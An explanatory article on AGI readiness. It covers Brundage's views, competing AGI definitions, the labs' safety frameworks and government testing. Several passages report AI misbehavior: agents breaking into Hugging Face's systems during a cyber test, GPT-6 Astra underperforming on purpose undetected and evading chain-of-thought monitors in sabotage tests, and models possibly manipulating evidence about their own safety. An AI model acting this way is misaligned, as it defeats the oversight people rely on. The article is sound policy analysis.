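# What it would mean to be ready for AGI

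## What does it mean to be ready for AGI?

AGI readiness means being prepared for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive or economically valuable work. It became a public question in October 2024, when Miles Brundage resigned as Senior Advisor for AGI Readiness at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. Brundage wrote that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready" and that the world was not ready either, according to Obsolete's *End of an Era*, which reproduces the farewell message to colleagues. Frontier labs, or frontier companies, develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, and include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

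### Brundage's statement

Brundage had spent six years at OpenAI, first as a researcher on its policy team, then as head of policy research, and finally as an adviser to executives and the board. He gave several reasons for leaving. OpenAI's limits on what he could publish had become too much for him, although he thought some were reasonable and had helped write them. He had already told the company's leaders much of what he thought they needed to do. He also expected to be more effective outside the industry, because he believed that people often dismiss industry warnings about AI as hype (Meyer, 2024, *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*).

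OpenAI dissolved the AGI Readiness team at the same time. Its economists moved under Ronnie Chatterji, the new chief economist, and the remaining staff went to other teams. In May 2024 the company had also disbanded its Superalignment team, which worked on how to make superintelligent systems safe. Obsolete took the two events as signs that the old OpenAI was gone. Brundage's own account was milder: he complained of corner-cutting across the industry, and traced it to a gap between private and public interests and to the difficulty of verifying how safe a company's systems are. OpenAI offered him funding, computing credits and early access to models, but he hesitated to accept in case they compromised his independence. He later founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which he directs, according to Lawfare's short biography, *Miles Brundage*.

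His rough definition of being ready for AGI was "readiness to safely, securely, and beneficially develop, deploy, and govern increasingly capable AI systems." Safety depends heavily on alignment, the degree to which an AI system pursues the goals its developers and users intend. Security includes protecting the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who copies them has the model. "Beneficially" is the broadest of the three terms, because a company can build a safe and secure system that still leaves many people worse off.

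The definition applies to both companies and the world, and Brundage judged the readiness of each separately. Companies do most of the developing and deploying, while governments do most of the governing. One company's care would not make the world ready if a careless rival released a similar model. Even a well-run government could face a company that had lost control of its systems.

Brundage also distinguished being ready in October 2024 from being on track to be ready by the time AGI arrived. He said that OpenAI's leadership would probably not dispute that nobody was ready yet. This is less alarming than it sounds, since few people prepare fully for a technology before it exists. He left open the harder question of whether the preparations would finish in time, but said the gaps were large enough to occupy him for the rest of his career.

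The words "increasingly capable" in the definition make readiness a matter of degree, with no fixed endpoint. Protections that suit one model may be too weak for its successor, so a company can become less ready without changing anything it does. Brundage, by contrast, simply said "not ready" and did not specify what level of preparation would count as ready.

### What counts as AGI

People who ask whether the world is ready for AGI disagree about what AGI would be. OpenAI defines it as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work." This definition is hard to apply. Around the start of 2026, the policy writer Dean Ball claimed that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 basically met it, but Ajeya Cotra, who edits the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, rejected the claim.

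*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a psychological standard, under which a system counts as AGI if it matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult." The standard covers ten broad abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists derived from decades of test results. The abilities are general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. Each contributes up to 10 percentage points, and a total of 100% means AGI. This total is a composite index, a single score made by weighting and adding many separate indicators.

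GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, scored 27%. GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%, with full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing. Both scored zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to learn new things and retain them. Because the abilities are weighted equally, a model could score zero on memory storage and still reach 90%, so the total is a poor guide to which ability is missing.

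A model could meet one of the two definitions without meeting the other. Hendrycks and colleagues say that they measure human-level cognition, not specialized know-how with economic value, and that their score does not directly predict automation. An employer might therefore automate a good deal of office work with a model that scores well under 100%. If so, a government that waited for a model to score 100% before preparing its unemployment system would be late.

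*Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) sorts systems by how well they perform, how general they are and how autonomously they act, instead of setting a single threshold for AGI. Its levels are modeled on those that engineers use for self-driving cars. They fit Brundage's idea that readiness is a matter of degree better than a single arrival date does.

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, explained in 2026 why the vagueness of "AGI" had begun to do harm. While AI was far from meeting any definition, people could use the term to point in a general direction. But AI's abilities improved unevenly, so the best systems now meet some people's definitions and fall well short of others'. Toner recommends naming the milestone that matters, such as fully automated AI research, AI as adaptable as people, or AI that no longer needs people to supply its energy and chips.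 This is useful for readiness because different milestones call for different preparations. Income support would help with mass job loss, for example, but not with an AI system that could survive without people.

The dispute intensified in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters that readers should decide for themselves whether the model qualified as AGI, but added, "For me personally, I do think we're there" (quoted more fully in Reece, 2026, *Reaching AGI*). Brockman also welcomed the public to "the AGI era", though Bauschard (2026) noted in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* that OpenAI made no official declaration. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, Brockman called AGI a "blurry thing" and said that OpenAI had once expected a moment everyone would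 recognize, which never came.

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, was blunter and said within days that "AGI has arrived." OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips, according to Revell (2026) in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived' after OpenAI unveils GPT-6*. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* noted that this was his second such announcement of the year. Huang's commercial interest is a reason to ask what test his claim is based on, though it does not make the claim false.

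AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) found no definition, test or threshold in either man's statement and added that no generally accepted test exists. Astra's results were strong but uneven. It scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, it scored 62.7% with the standard setup and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning between moves. The organization behind ARC-AGI-3 warns that even a perfect score would not prove AGI.

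One of the proposed tests that AGI Society considered comes from Brundage's own bet with Gary Marcus, a scientist and well-known skeptic of generative AI. The bet, at 10:1 odds, is on what AI will be able to do by the end of 2027. They list ten very different tasks and would treat success at eight as strong evidence of generality. Some of the tasks call for writing or discoveries worthy of a major prize, which most people could not produce, so a system might fail this test and still exceed the average adult.

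Researchers do not agree with one another either. In *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, Musser interviewed Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, who dates AGI to the first large language models because they could attempt an open-ended range of tasks. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would learn from far less text than today's models consume. They disagree about what generality is, so more test results are unlikely to settle the matter. If a readiness plan starts only when everyone agrees that AGI is here, it may never be carried out.

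### The 2023 scorecard

Brundage (2023) avoided this difficulty in *Scoring Humanity's Progress on AI Governance*, written before he left OpenAI, by deliberately saying little about AGI. He thought the policy problems look much the same at most stages of AI development. A few leading companies hold most of the computing power, their capabilities spread to smaller companies, and people can use the technology for defense or attack. The scorecard listed six ingredients of success and gave each a school-style grade.

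| Ingredient | What it requires | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Shared understanding | Broad agreement on the benefits and dangers of AI, so that companies and countries see a common interest | B- |
| Technical tooling | Rapid progress on alignment, on understanding the inside of models, on tests for dangerous abilities and on ways to prove how a developer trained a model | C- |
| Regulatory infrastructure | Reporting and licensing rules, third-party audits, incident reports, liability insurance and oversight of computing power | C+ |
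| Legitimate decision-making | Public input into companies' choices, better-informed democratic governments and more openness about private decisions | D+ |
| Societal resilience | Means of telling people and genuine media from fakes, public knowledge of AI, stronger safety nets and worldwide sharing of the economic gains | F |
| Differential technological development | Deliberate investment in defenses, such as better cybersecurity, before hostile or misaligned AI outmatches people | D+ |

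Shared understanding got the highest grade, a B-, because the public already saw the risks as significant and policymakers had begun to talk about them. Brundage thought it would eventually improve the other ingredients, and said his overall optimism was closer to the B- than to the lower grades. Regulation got a C+ because Washington had given it serious attention for a few months and the European Union was preparing its AI Act. Too few people were doing technical work, and some of them were spending their time running small start-ups.

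The low grades partly reflect high standards. For legitimate decision-making, Brundage wanted every person to have something like equal influence over AI, a standard no existing technology meets. He also noted that authoritarian governments might limit the score whatever companies did. He gave societal resilience a failing grade because deepfakes and voice scams were already spreading, and labels for AI-made content could not keep up with each new tool. He thought few policymakers had grasped how contentious job losses would become. On steering technology toward defense, he thought nearly everything good happening with AI was the result of market demand.

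These grades were forecasts. Brundage imagined that AGI or superintelligence would arrive within the decade, assumed that each trend would continue, and asked how people would judge the effort in retrospect. Even an A- would not have meant that the world was ready in May 2023. His resignation post had left open whether preparations are on track, and in the scorecard he judged that those for societal resilience were not. The grades are one person's judgment, and he admitted that he had no airtight argument that the six ingredients would be enough. He also said he would probably never award an A, because he wanted people to keep looking for gaps.

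### From a better world to avoiding the worst

The 2023 list aimed for a fairer world as well as a safe one. By 2026 Brundage had sharply reduced this goal. He had written in late 2024 that the United States needed comprehensive AI regulation by the end of 2025, and the deadline passed without it. In *We're in Triage Mode for AI Policy* he argued that the best realistic outcome was to "80/20" the problem, removing 80% of the risk with 20% of the effort that an earlier start and slower progress would have allowed.

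The effort would go into preventing a few extreme outcomes, such as an AI-enabled biological weapon that kills billions, a takeover by AI systems, and a stable worldwide dictatorship. Brundage expected that society would fail to prevent some lesser disasters, including an unjust economic transition, widespread addiction to AI, and terrorist attacks that kill thousands or even millions. Protecting people from economic disruption was part of success under the 2023 scorecard, but by 2026 he hoped for it without planning on it. He made this change because he thought time had run short, not because he had decided that it mattered less.

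He blamed the shortage largely on four opportunities that governments and companies missed in 2025:

- Strong regulation. Industry lobbying weakened California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, and political pressure from the United States threatened enforcement of the EU's AI Act. Companies had to publish a safety policy, but nobody required it to be good or had outsiders check that they followed it.
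- Prevention of misuse. Governments cut public health programs, made no large advance commitments to buy vaccines, and did little to repair open-source software before AI-assisted attackers could exploit it.
- Safety and security research on a large scale. Funding lagged far behind spending on new capabilities, and companies withheld information that outside researchers needed.
- Auditing on a large scale. There were too few qualified auditors to examine hundreds of AI companies, which left a few dozen at most.

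Brundage runs an organization that promotes auditing, so it is unsurprising that auditing is on the list. His essay is also partly optimistic. He thinks that AI safety is easier than some people claim, that companies have a selfish interest in avoiding catastrophe, and that AI will help with its own governance. But he worries that people in a hurry skip precautions they know how to take.

### Five recurring criteria

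Brundage and other writers on readiness return to five criteria, however they define AGI. Two of these are alignment and the security of model weights. RAND, an American research organization, grades weight security from SL1 to SL5 by the strength of the attacker it should withstand. Frontier companies describe their plans for alignment and weight security in published policies called safety frameworks. These set capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which stronger protections become necessary.

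With verification and auditing, the public would not have to take those companies at their word. In a frontier AI audit, outside experts use non-public information to check a company's safety and security claims. AI Assurance Levels, from AAL-1 to AAL-4, indicate how much confidence to place in the experts' conclusions. Government expertise matters because officials have to understand what the auditors and companies tell them. For this reason, Brundage asked Congress in his resignation post to fund the US AI Safety Institute and the bureau that oversees exports of advanced chips. The remaining criterion is social and economic resilience, the ability of institutions, infrastructure and people to withstand and recover from harm or disruption caused by AI.

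## What do AI companies' own safety frameworks require?

The frontier companies' safety frameworks imply that a company is ready for a model if the protections for each dangerous capability are working by the time the model has that capability. They do not define AGI readiness, and this implied standard is narrower than Brundage's "safely, securely, and beneficially." Anthropic, for example, limits its framework to catastrophic risks and handles other harms through its usage policy and its research on society.

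Companies wrote these policies voluntarily, but GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes them as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act.

### Anthropic's four thresholds

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July 8, has four capability thresholds. For each one, Anthropic gives a plan it expects to carry out whatever its rivals do, and a more demanding recommendation for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow alone.

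| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| **Known chemical or biological weapons.** A model significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use them | Keep or improve its current "ASL-3" protections, which include filters, access controls and continual testing for ways around them | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, by using the model or by stealing it |
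| **New chemical or biological weapons.** A model replaces the rare specialist, one of perhaps hundreds in the world, whom a well-funded team would otherwise need | Extend those protections to more uses and warn policymakers about the most worrying threats | The same argument for well-resourced attackers, with security of roughly RAND SL4 |
| **Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings.** People rely heavily on a model that could plausibly commit sabotage and so raise the odds of a later catastrophe | Describe the model's abilities, tendencies and monitoring in public risk reports | A strong argument that the model will not carry out such sabotage |
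| **Automated research.** A model fully automates or dramatically accelerates the work of top research teams | Ambitious security research, close monitoring of all critical AI development, systematic alignment tests and outside review of risk reports | Strong arguments that neither top-tier states nor the company's own staff could use the model for a catastrophe, and that it lacks dangerous goals or is otherwise unlikely to cause one |

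The industry recommendations mostly call for arguments rather than particular controls. Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy had fixed lists of controls, grouped into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), but Anthropic came to think these lists were too rigid for future models. However, companies can disagree about what makes an argument strong. Anthropic acknowledges this and says the best solution is probably for third parties to decide which arguments are good enough.

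The argument about dangerous goals is especially hard to make because AI systems that do much of a company's research may also produce much of the evidence about their own safety. Anthropic wants anyone assessing such a model to consider that it may have manipulated that evidence.

By September 2026, Anthropic's models had passed the first threshold. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 concluded that the model could meaningfully help a person with basic training make a known weapon, but could not replace rare experts. The company was somewhat uncertain about the second judgment. It also raised its estimate of catastrophic misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" after recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests.

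### The RAND security levels

RAND published its five security levels in a 2024 report on protecting model weights. SL1 should stop amateurs, SL2 should stop opportunistic attacks by professionals, and SL3 should stop criminal gangs and insiders. SL4 should withstand the standard operations of the world's leading hacking organizations, most of which belong to states. SL5 should withstand the top-priority operations of the most capable states.

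RAND judged that a company could not reach SL5 without government help. A state that badly wants a model can spend years trying to steal it, combining unknown software flaws with spies among the staff and physical access to equipment. Companies lack the intelligence that governments have about such attackers, and some of the defenses still need years of research.

This makes Anthropic's recommendation for automated research look slightly too low. Anthropic wants protection against top-tier states but suggests security of roughly SL4, and a state might make targeting a system that automates AI research its top priority. Anthropic adds that the protection should match the strongest plausible attacker outside a credible safety regime, so companies inside the regime would not have to treat each other as threats.

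### How Anthropic measures automated AI research

For now, Anthropic tests for automated research only in AI, where it thinks models are probably strongest and progress is easier to assess. A model or a trend can meet the threshold in two ways.

One is full replacement, which would require Anthropic's models to be able to do the work of all its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. If those employees cost $1 billion a year, models that could do the same work for up to $5 billion a year would qualify.

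The other is a doubling of the rate of progress, which means two years' progress in one. Anthropic gives an example in which a company's computing power triples in a year and its algorithms become three times as efficient. Together these make a 9-fold gain:

3 × 3 = 9

A second year at the same rate would multiply the gain by 9 again. A company that fits both years into one therefore achieves an 81-fold gain, not an 18-fold one:

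9 × 9 = 81

Anthropic compares the new rate with both the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has observed without such help over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that automation, rather than extra staff or chips, caused a substantial part of the doubling. Finally, the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

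Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily double the rate of progress, because they might have twice as many ideas but have to wait for the same chips to test them.

A revision in July 2026 narrowed the threshold further. If AI tools kept progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed sharply, Anthropic would not count this as meeting the threshold, because a steady trend gives no strong reason to expect acceleration. A company could therefore depend on AI for most of its research and still fall below the threshold. The threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway self-improvement, which Anthropic admits has been difficult to define.

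### Anthropic meets the threshold

On November 10, 2026, Anthropic stated in a revised prospectus for its stock market listing that it had met this threshold, because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces how the wording had changed. On October 26, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterward. On November 2, it added that this had already happened and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

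The determination was not based on any current model. Anthropic had released Claude Mythos 5.2 the day before and, though uncertain, did not think the model met the threshold. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, also thought the model probably could not fully automate AI research.

Companies have a good reason to count expected progress. By the time an acceleration shows up in test scores, the research behind it is finished, so a company that waits for proof will strengthen its protections late. But forecasts are harder for outsiders to check than scores. Zinner points out that Anthropic did not say which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when.

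Anthropic had set itself target dates for the relevant protections in its Frontier Safety Roadmap. In the May 2026 version, it thought that AI might automate or dramatically accelerate top-level research as soon as early 2027, and it expected to have achieved most of its goals by then. The determination came slightly earlier than that, while several of the dates were still ahead:

| Goal | Target date |
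|---|---|
| Proposals to help policymakers manage AI risks | July 1, 2026 |
| First phase of the unconventional security research | September 30, 2026, moved from May 15 |
| Systematic checks that training and behavior match Claude's published principles | October 1, 2026 |
| Internal testing of safeguards that outperforms hundreds of outside bounty hunters | January 1, 2027 |
| Automated investigation of attacks | January 1, 2027 |
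| Central records of all critical AI development, with AI searching them for threats | January 1, 2027 |
| A strong majority of a long list of security improvements | July 1, 2027 |

Anthropic may have finished some of this work early, and when a threshold is met because a company expects certain models, there is some time before those models exist. But the deadline for the largest security project was almost eight months after the determination. Anthropic had delayed the unconventional research to put more people on that project. It had also become skeptical that isolated computer networks, one of the ideas under study, would be feasible within a year or two.

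Anthropic already had its ASL-3 protections in place and hoped they would stop most attempts to steal its model weights, but it would not guarantee that they would work against future attackers. This is a weaker claim than meeting SL4. Access to the newest model also depended on the user. Anyone could use Claude Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards for biology and cybersecurity, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Organizations had to apply for Mythos 5.2, which is the same underlying model.

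The clearest consequence of meeting the threshold is outside review; Anthropic does not have to stop. If a risk report covers a model that crosses the threshold, and omits so much that readers cannot judge its conclusions, at least one expert with no financial interest in Anthropic must see the fuller version and publish an assessment. On a literal reading, the November statement did not trigger this requirement, because it concerned future models.

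*Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛* (杨, 2026) reported that Anthropic also said in the November 2 filing that it had no plans to let Claude design and build its successors without substantial human oversight and understanding, even if this became technically possible. The company was considering changing its policy to preserve human control.

### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

In the first version of its safety policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. GovAI notes that this commitment remained through version 2.2. Version 3.0 removed it in February 2026.

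Anthropic's reason was a collective action problem. The danger to the world depends on every developer, so one company's restraint may achieve little. If a careful company paused while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do safety research on the best models. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead."

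The writer Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises on which many people had based important decisions. For example, someone who joined Anthropic because it had promised to pause could not take that decision back.

*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defense of the change published the same day, replies that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions included a specific warning that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. The defense concedes that it was easy to get the impression of a binding promise.

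This reply answers the charge of bad faith better than it answers the practical complaint. A promise to pause matters most when rivals are close behind, because a company is then most tempted to continue. If the company can withdraw the promise because rivals are close, the promise offers little protection. Anthropic also acknowledged that the situation it feared, in which reckless companies overtake a careful one that has paused, had not yet arisen.

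Anthropic still makes some conditional promises to delay models. If a model crosses the AI research threshold and Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. It will also delay if all its relevant competitors have strong protections and its own are worse. Neither promise applies in a close race with a competitor that lacks strong protections. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the prospectus that the company would not slow frontier AI development on its own.

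### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. It concerns severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Each category has two thresholds, High and Critical.

A High model significantly increases an existing danger. OpenAI must have security controls while developing such a model, and safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before releasing it. A Critical model creates a new kind of danger with no ready precedent. For these models, OpenAI must also have safeguards during development, even if it never plans a release, because the model could cause harm from inside the company. The 2025 text did not specify safeguards for Critical models and required OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified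 them.

OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement is fully automated AI research. One sign would be a superhuman AI research scientist. Another would be a full generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months. This fivefold speedup is much greater than Anthropic's doubling, although the two companies use different baselines.

OpenAI also made an exception for competition, well before Anthropic rewrote its policy. AiNews' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* reported that OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 critique, found the new structure more sensible than the old one and welcomed its attention to misaligned models inside the company. But the critique concluded that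 the document "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI had not stated how confident it must be that its safeguards work.

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. The third version of its Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, covers weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, automated AI research and models that might resist human control. It links its levels to RAND's scale and recommends roughly SL4 for a model that can fully automate AI research. Google DeepMind also warns that one company's security achieves much less if others do not match it. So all three companies make some allowance for what their rivals do.

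### GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at the Critical level, so it tested what the framework means in practice. The episode began in the summer of 2026, when AI agents running on a different model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI. In response, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks while it secured its research systems.

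OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on August 7 that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra. OpenAI paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, restricted access to networks and tools, and extended automatic monitoring to all uses of Astra as an agent. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called this possibly the first public case of a frontier company slowing a model because of cyber risks.

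OpenAI estimated in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the models it watched. The company's largest planned training run was still on hold at that point and restarted on August 28. The pause weakens the claim that no company can slow down alone, but it lasted only weeks and followed a break-in that gave OpenAI its own reasons to stop.

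On September 1, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its model Astra was Critical for cybersecurity. With the right tools, it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. Experts had watched it do this with a hardened web browser and operating system. In the same announcement, OpenAI judged the safeguards sufficient for release.

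The evidence for those safeguards was substantial. Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. OpenAI also ran a simulation based on the Hugging Face break-in, in which a model could attack the surrounding systems instead of solving its task. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried to do so in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. However, Astra did not refuse about one in twelve of the trick requests, so other layers of protection would have to stop those.

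OpenAI released Astra on September 3, 27 days after its first warning, and initially limited access to the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. Whether it followed its own framework depends on how strictly one reads the instruction to halt. OpenAI never stopped all work on Astra and continued smaller-scale training under tighter controls. In its defense, it did not designate the model Critical until September 1, and by then it had described the stronger safeguards it thought such a model needed. But OpenAI itself decided when the model crossed the threshold, what the new standard would be and whether it had met that standard. It had also announced in August that the framework needed revision.

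OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra was better aligned than Sol but harder to monitor. OpenAI's monitors read a model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before it acts. Astra had more control over what it wrote there and was less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told it to perform badly on purpose, it could do so undetected, and it sometimes evaded the monitors during sabotage tasks.

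People instructed Astra to misbehave in these tests, so the results do not show that it would misbehave without such instructions. They do make OpenAI's safeguards more dependent on alignment, because monitoring is supposed to catch whatever alignment misses. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, discussed the unsolved problem of alignment in an essay the same month, *An Alien Mind*. OpenAI's stated goal is to align future models so well that they never set off the monitors.

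## What would governments and society need?

OpenAI judged for itself that GPT-6 Astra was safe enough to release. A government that wanted to check that judgment would need people who can test models and a way to get information from companies. Society would also need defenses that still work when a company's safeguards fail.

### Policies for an uncertain future

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies signed a letter asking the US government to help develop the tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The Institute for Progress, or IFP, an American think tank, found the letter vague and thinly justified but agreed that some preparation was warranted. It proposed 23 measures in seven areas:

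| Area | Number of measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency about automated AI research | 2 | Laws on incident reports and protection for whistleblowers |
| State capacity | 3 | At least $84 million a year for the government's AI testing center |
| Risk management strategy | 1 | Guidelines for a sudden rise in AI capabilities |
| Verification technology | 6 | A data center whose owner can prove what its chips are doing |
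| Resilience | 2 | An early-warning system for new pathogens |
| Extending the US lead in AI | 7 | Tighter export controls on chips and chipmaking machines |
| International cooperation | 2 | Joint risk guidelines with China |

The measures on state capacity focus on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the renamed US AI Safety Institute. IFP wants it to have 184 staff but considers its powers more important than its size. CAISI would have a direct line to a senior White House or cabinet-level official and would station staff inside frontier companies. It would also pay companies for safety and security work, which could make it a less independent judge of that work. Other agencies would use its expertise in their own fields. The Treasury, for example, would use it to address financial risks. Intelligence agencies would track AI research in China and help American companies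 catch spies.

Officials need this access because current law gives them little. According to IFP, neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act would have required OpenAI to disclose that its models had broken into other companies' systems that summer.

In *Radical Optionality* (2026), the legal researchers Winter and Bullock recommend that governments avoid heavy regulation for now and build the ability to regulate well later. They want companies to report risks to the government, submit to audits and not retaliate against whistleblowers. They also want governments to hire more experts than they currently need, because recruiting experts and setting up secure ways to share information takes years.

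Winter and Bullock think early rules can go out of date quickly. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the base model of a leading system. Winter and Bullock would therefore let an agency define which models the law covers and update the definition as needed.

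A third set of proposals came from a meeting of about 80 people from government, industry and research at the US Capitol in September 2025. They disagreed about when AGI would arrive and whether the term was useful, but broadly supported "no-regrets" preparations. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) lists six options:

- definitions of advanced AI based on what it can do, with warning signs to watch for
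- government testing and safety standards
- war games and contingency plans
- secure channels through which companies can report incidents
- a coordination hub modeled partly on the National Counterterrorism Center
- closer work with allies, especially those that help make AI chips

All three proposals favor measures that would be worth having even if AGI came late. For example, a system that detects engineered viruses would also detect natural outbreaks, and fixing security flaws in software also keeps out ordinary criminals. Winter and Bullock accept more waste than the others. They would spend almost unlimited public money because they think even a 5% chance of helping would justify it, and they concede that most of their measures would be redundant if AI stopped improving.

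This approach's weakness is that it favors measures useful in many futures over measures essential in one. A plan to halt a dangerous training run has little value if AGI is decades away, but could matter more than anything else if AGI is a year away. IFP partly allows for this by treating its CAISI budget as a minimum and saying that managing automated AI research would probably take far more.

### Government testing in practice

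The United Kingdom had an early lead in expertise. Its AI Security Institute (AISI) receives roughly ten times as much funding as CAISI, according to Winter and Bullock. In November 2026, AISI ran a pre-release test of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, a simulated company network that had taken five months to design, build and secure. Unlike AISI's earlier tests, this one had no deliberate weakness for a model to find.

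GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, typically taking 15.4 hours and costing $168 (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026). GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs, but typically took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. In April, by comparison, a model completed the AI Security Institute's simulation of a small, weakly defended network for the first time (AI Security Institute, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026).

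AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result does not mean that an ordinary user could do the same. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. A real company might notice an intruder during those 15 hours.

AISI's findings gave the public independent evidence for OpenAI's decision to rate both models Critical for cybersecurity. But AISI's hardest test, Zero Energy, was hard enough for only one round of testing. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected it "to hold for a lot longer." Two models now succeed every time, so AISI needs a harder network to tell whether the next model is more likely to break in. Testing institutes need steady funding to keep replacing their tests, which go out of date about as quickly as the models do.

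The US government relied more on pressure. A June 2026 executive order called for a "voluntary framework" that would give officials access to top models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. On June 12, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on July 1. OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) concluded that this amounts to licensing in practice.

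These events show that the government could stop a release quickly, which is part of being ready, but not that it could do so fairly or predictably. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Without published standards, a company cannot know what it must do to pass, and outsiders cannot tell whether officials treat rivals equally.

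Winter and Bullock had considered the objection that a government with more power to regulate will use it too readily. They replied that testing, reporting and hiring are hard to abuse, and they deliberately left broader emergency powers off their list. The June action supports part of their case. The Commerce Department did not need a new AI law to act, because it used a tool designed for exports. This suggests that a government without suitable powers may use ones designed for other purposes.

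### The cryptography disclosure

On December 5, 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), the companies said they had promptly told the US government and consulted it on what to make public and when. They withheld their methods and did not name the affected algorithms. They said they saw no immediate threat to the public.

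The remedy, post-quantum cryptography, already existed. It is designed to withstand quantum computers, which could break much of the encryption in use today. The US standards for it use different mathematics and do not share the newly found weaknesses. On December 2 the US government urged organizations to switch sooner, and eight large technology companies endorsed the call in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic, which had planned to finish their own switch several years from now, moved the date to the first half of 2027.

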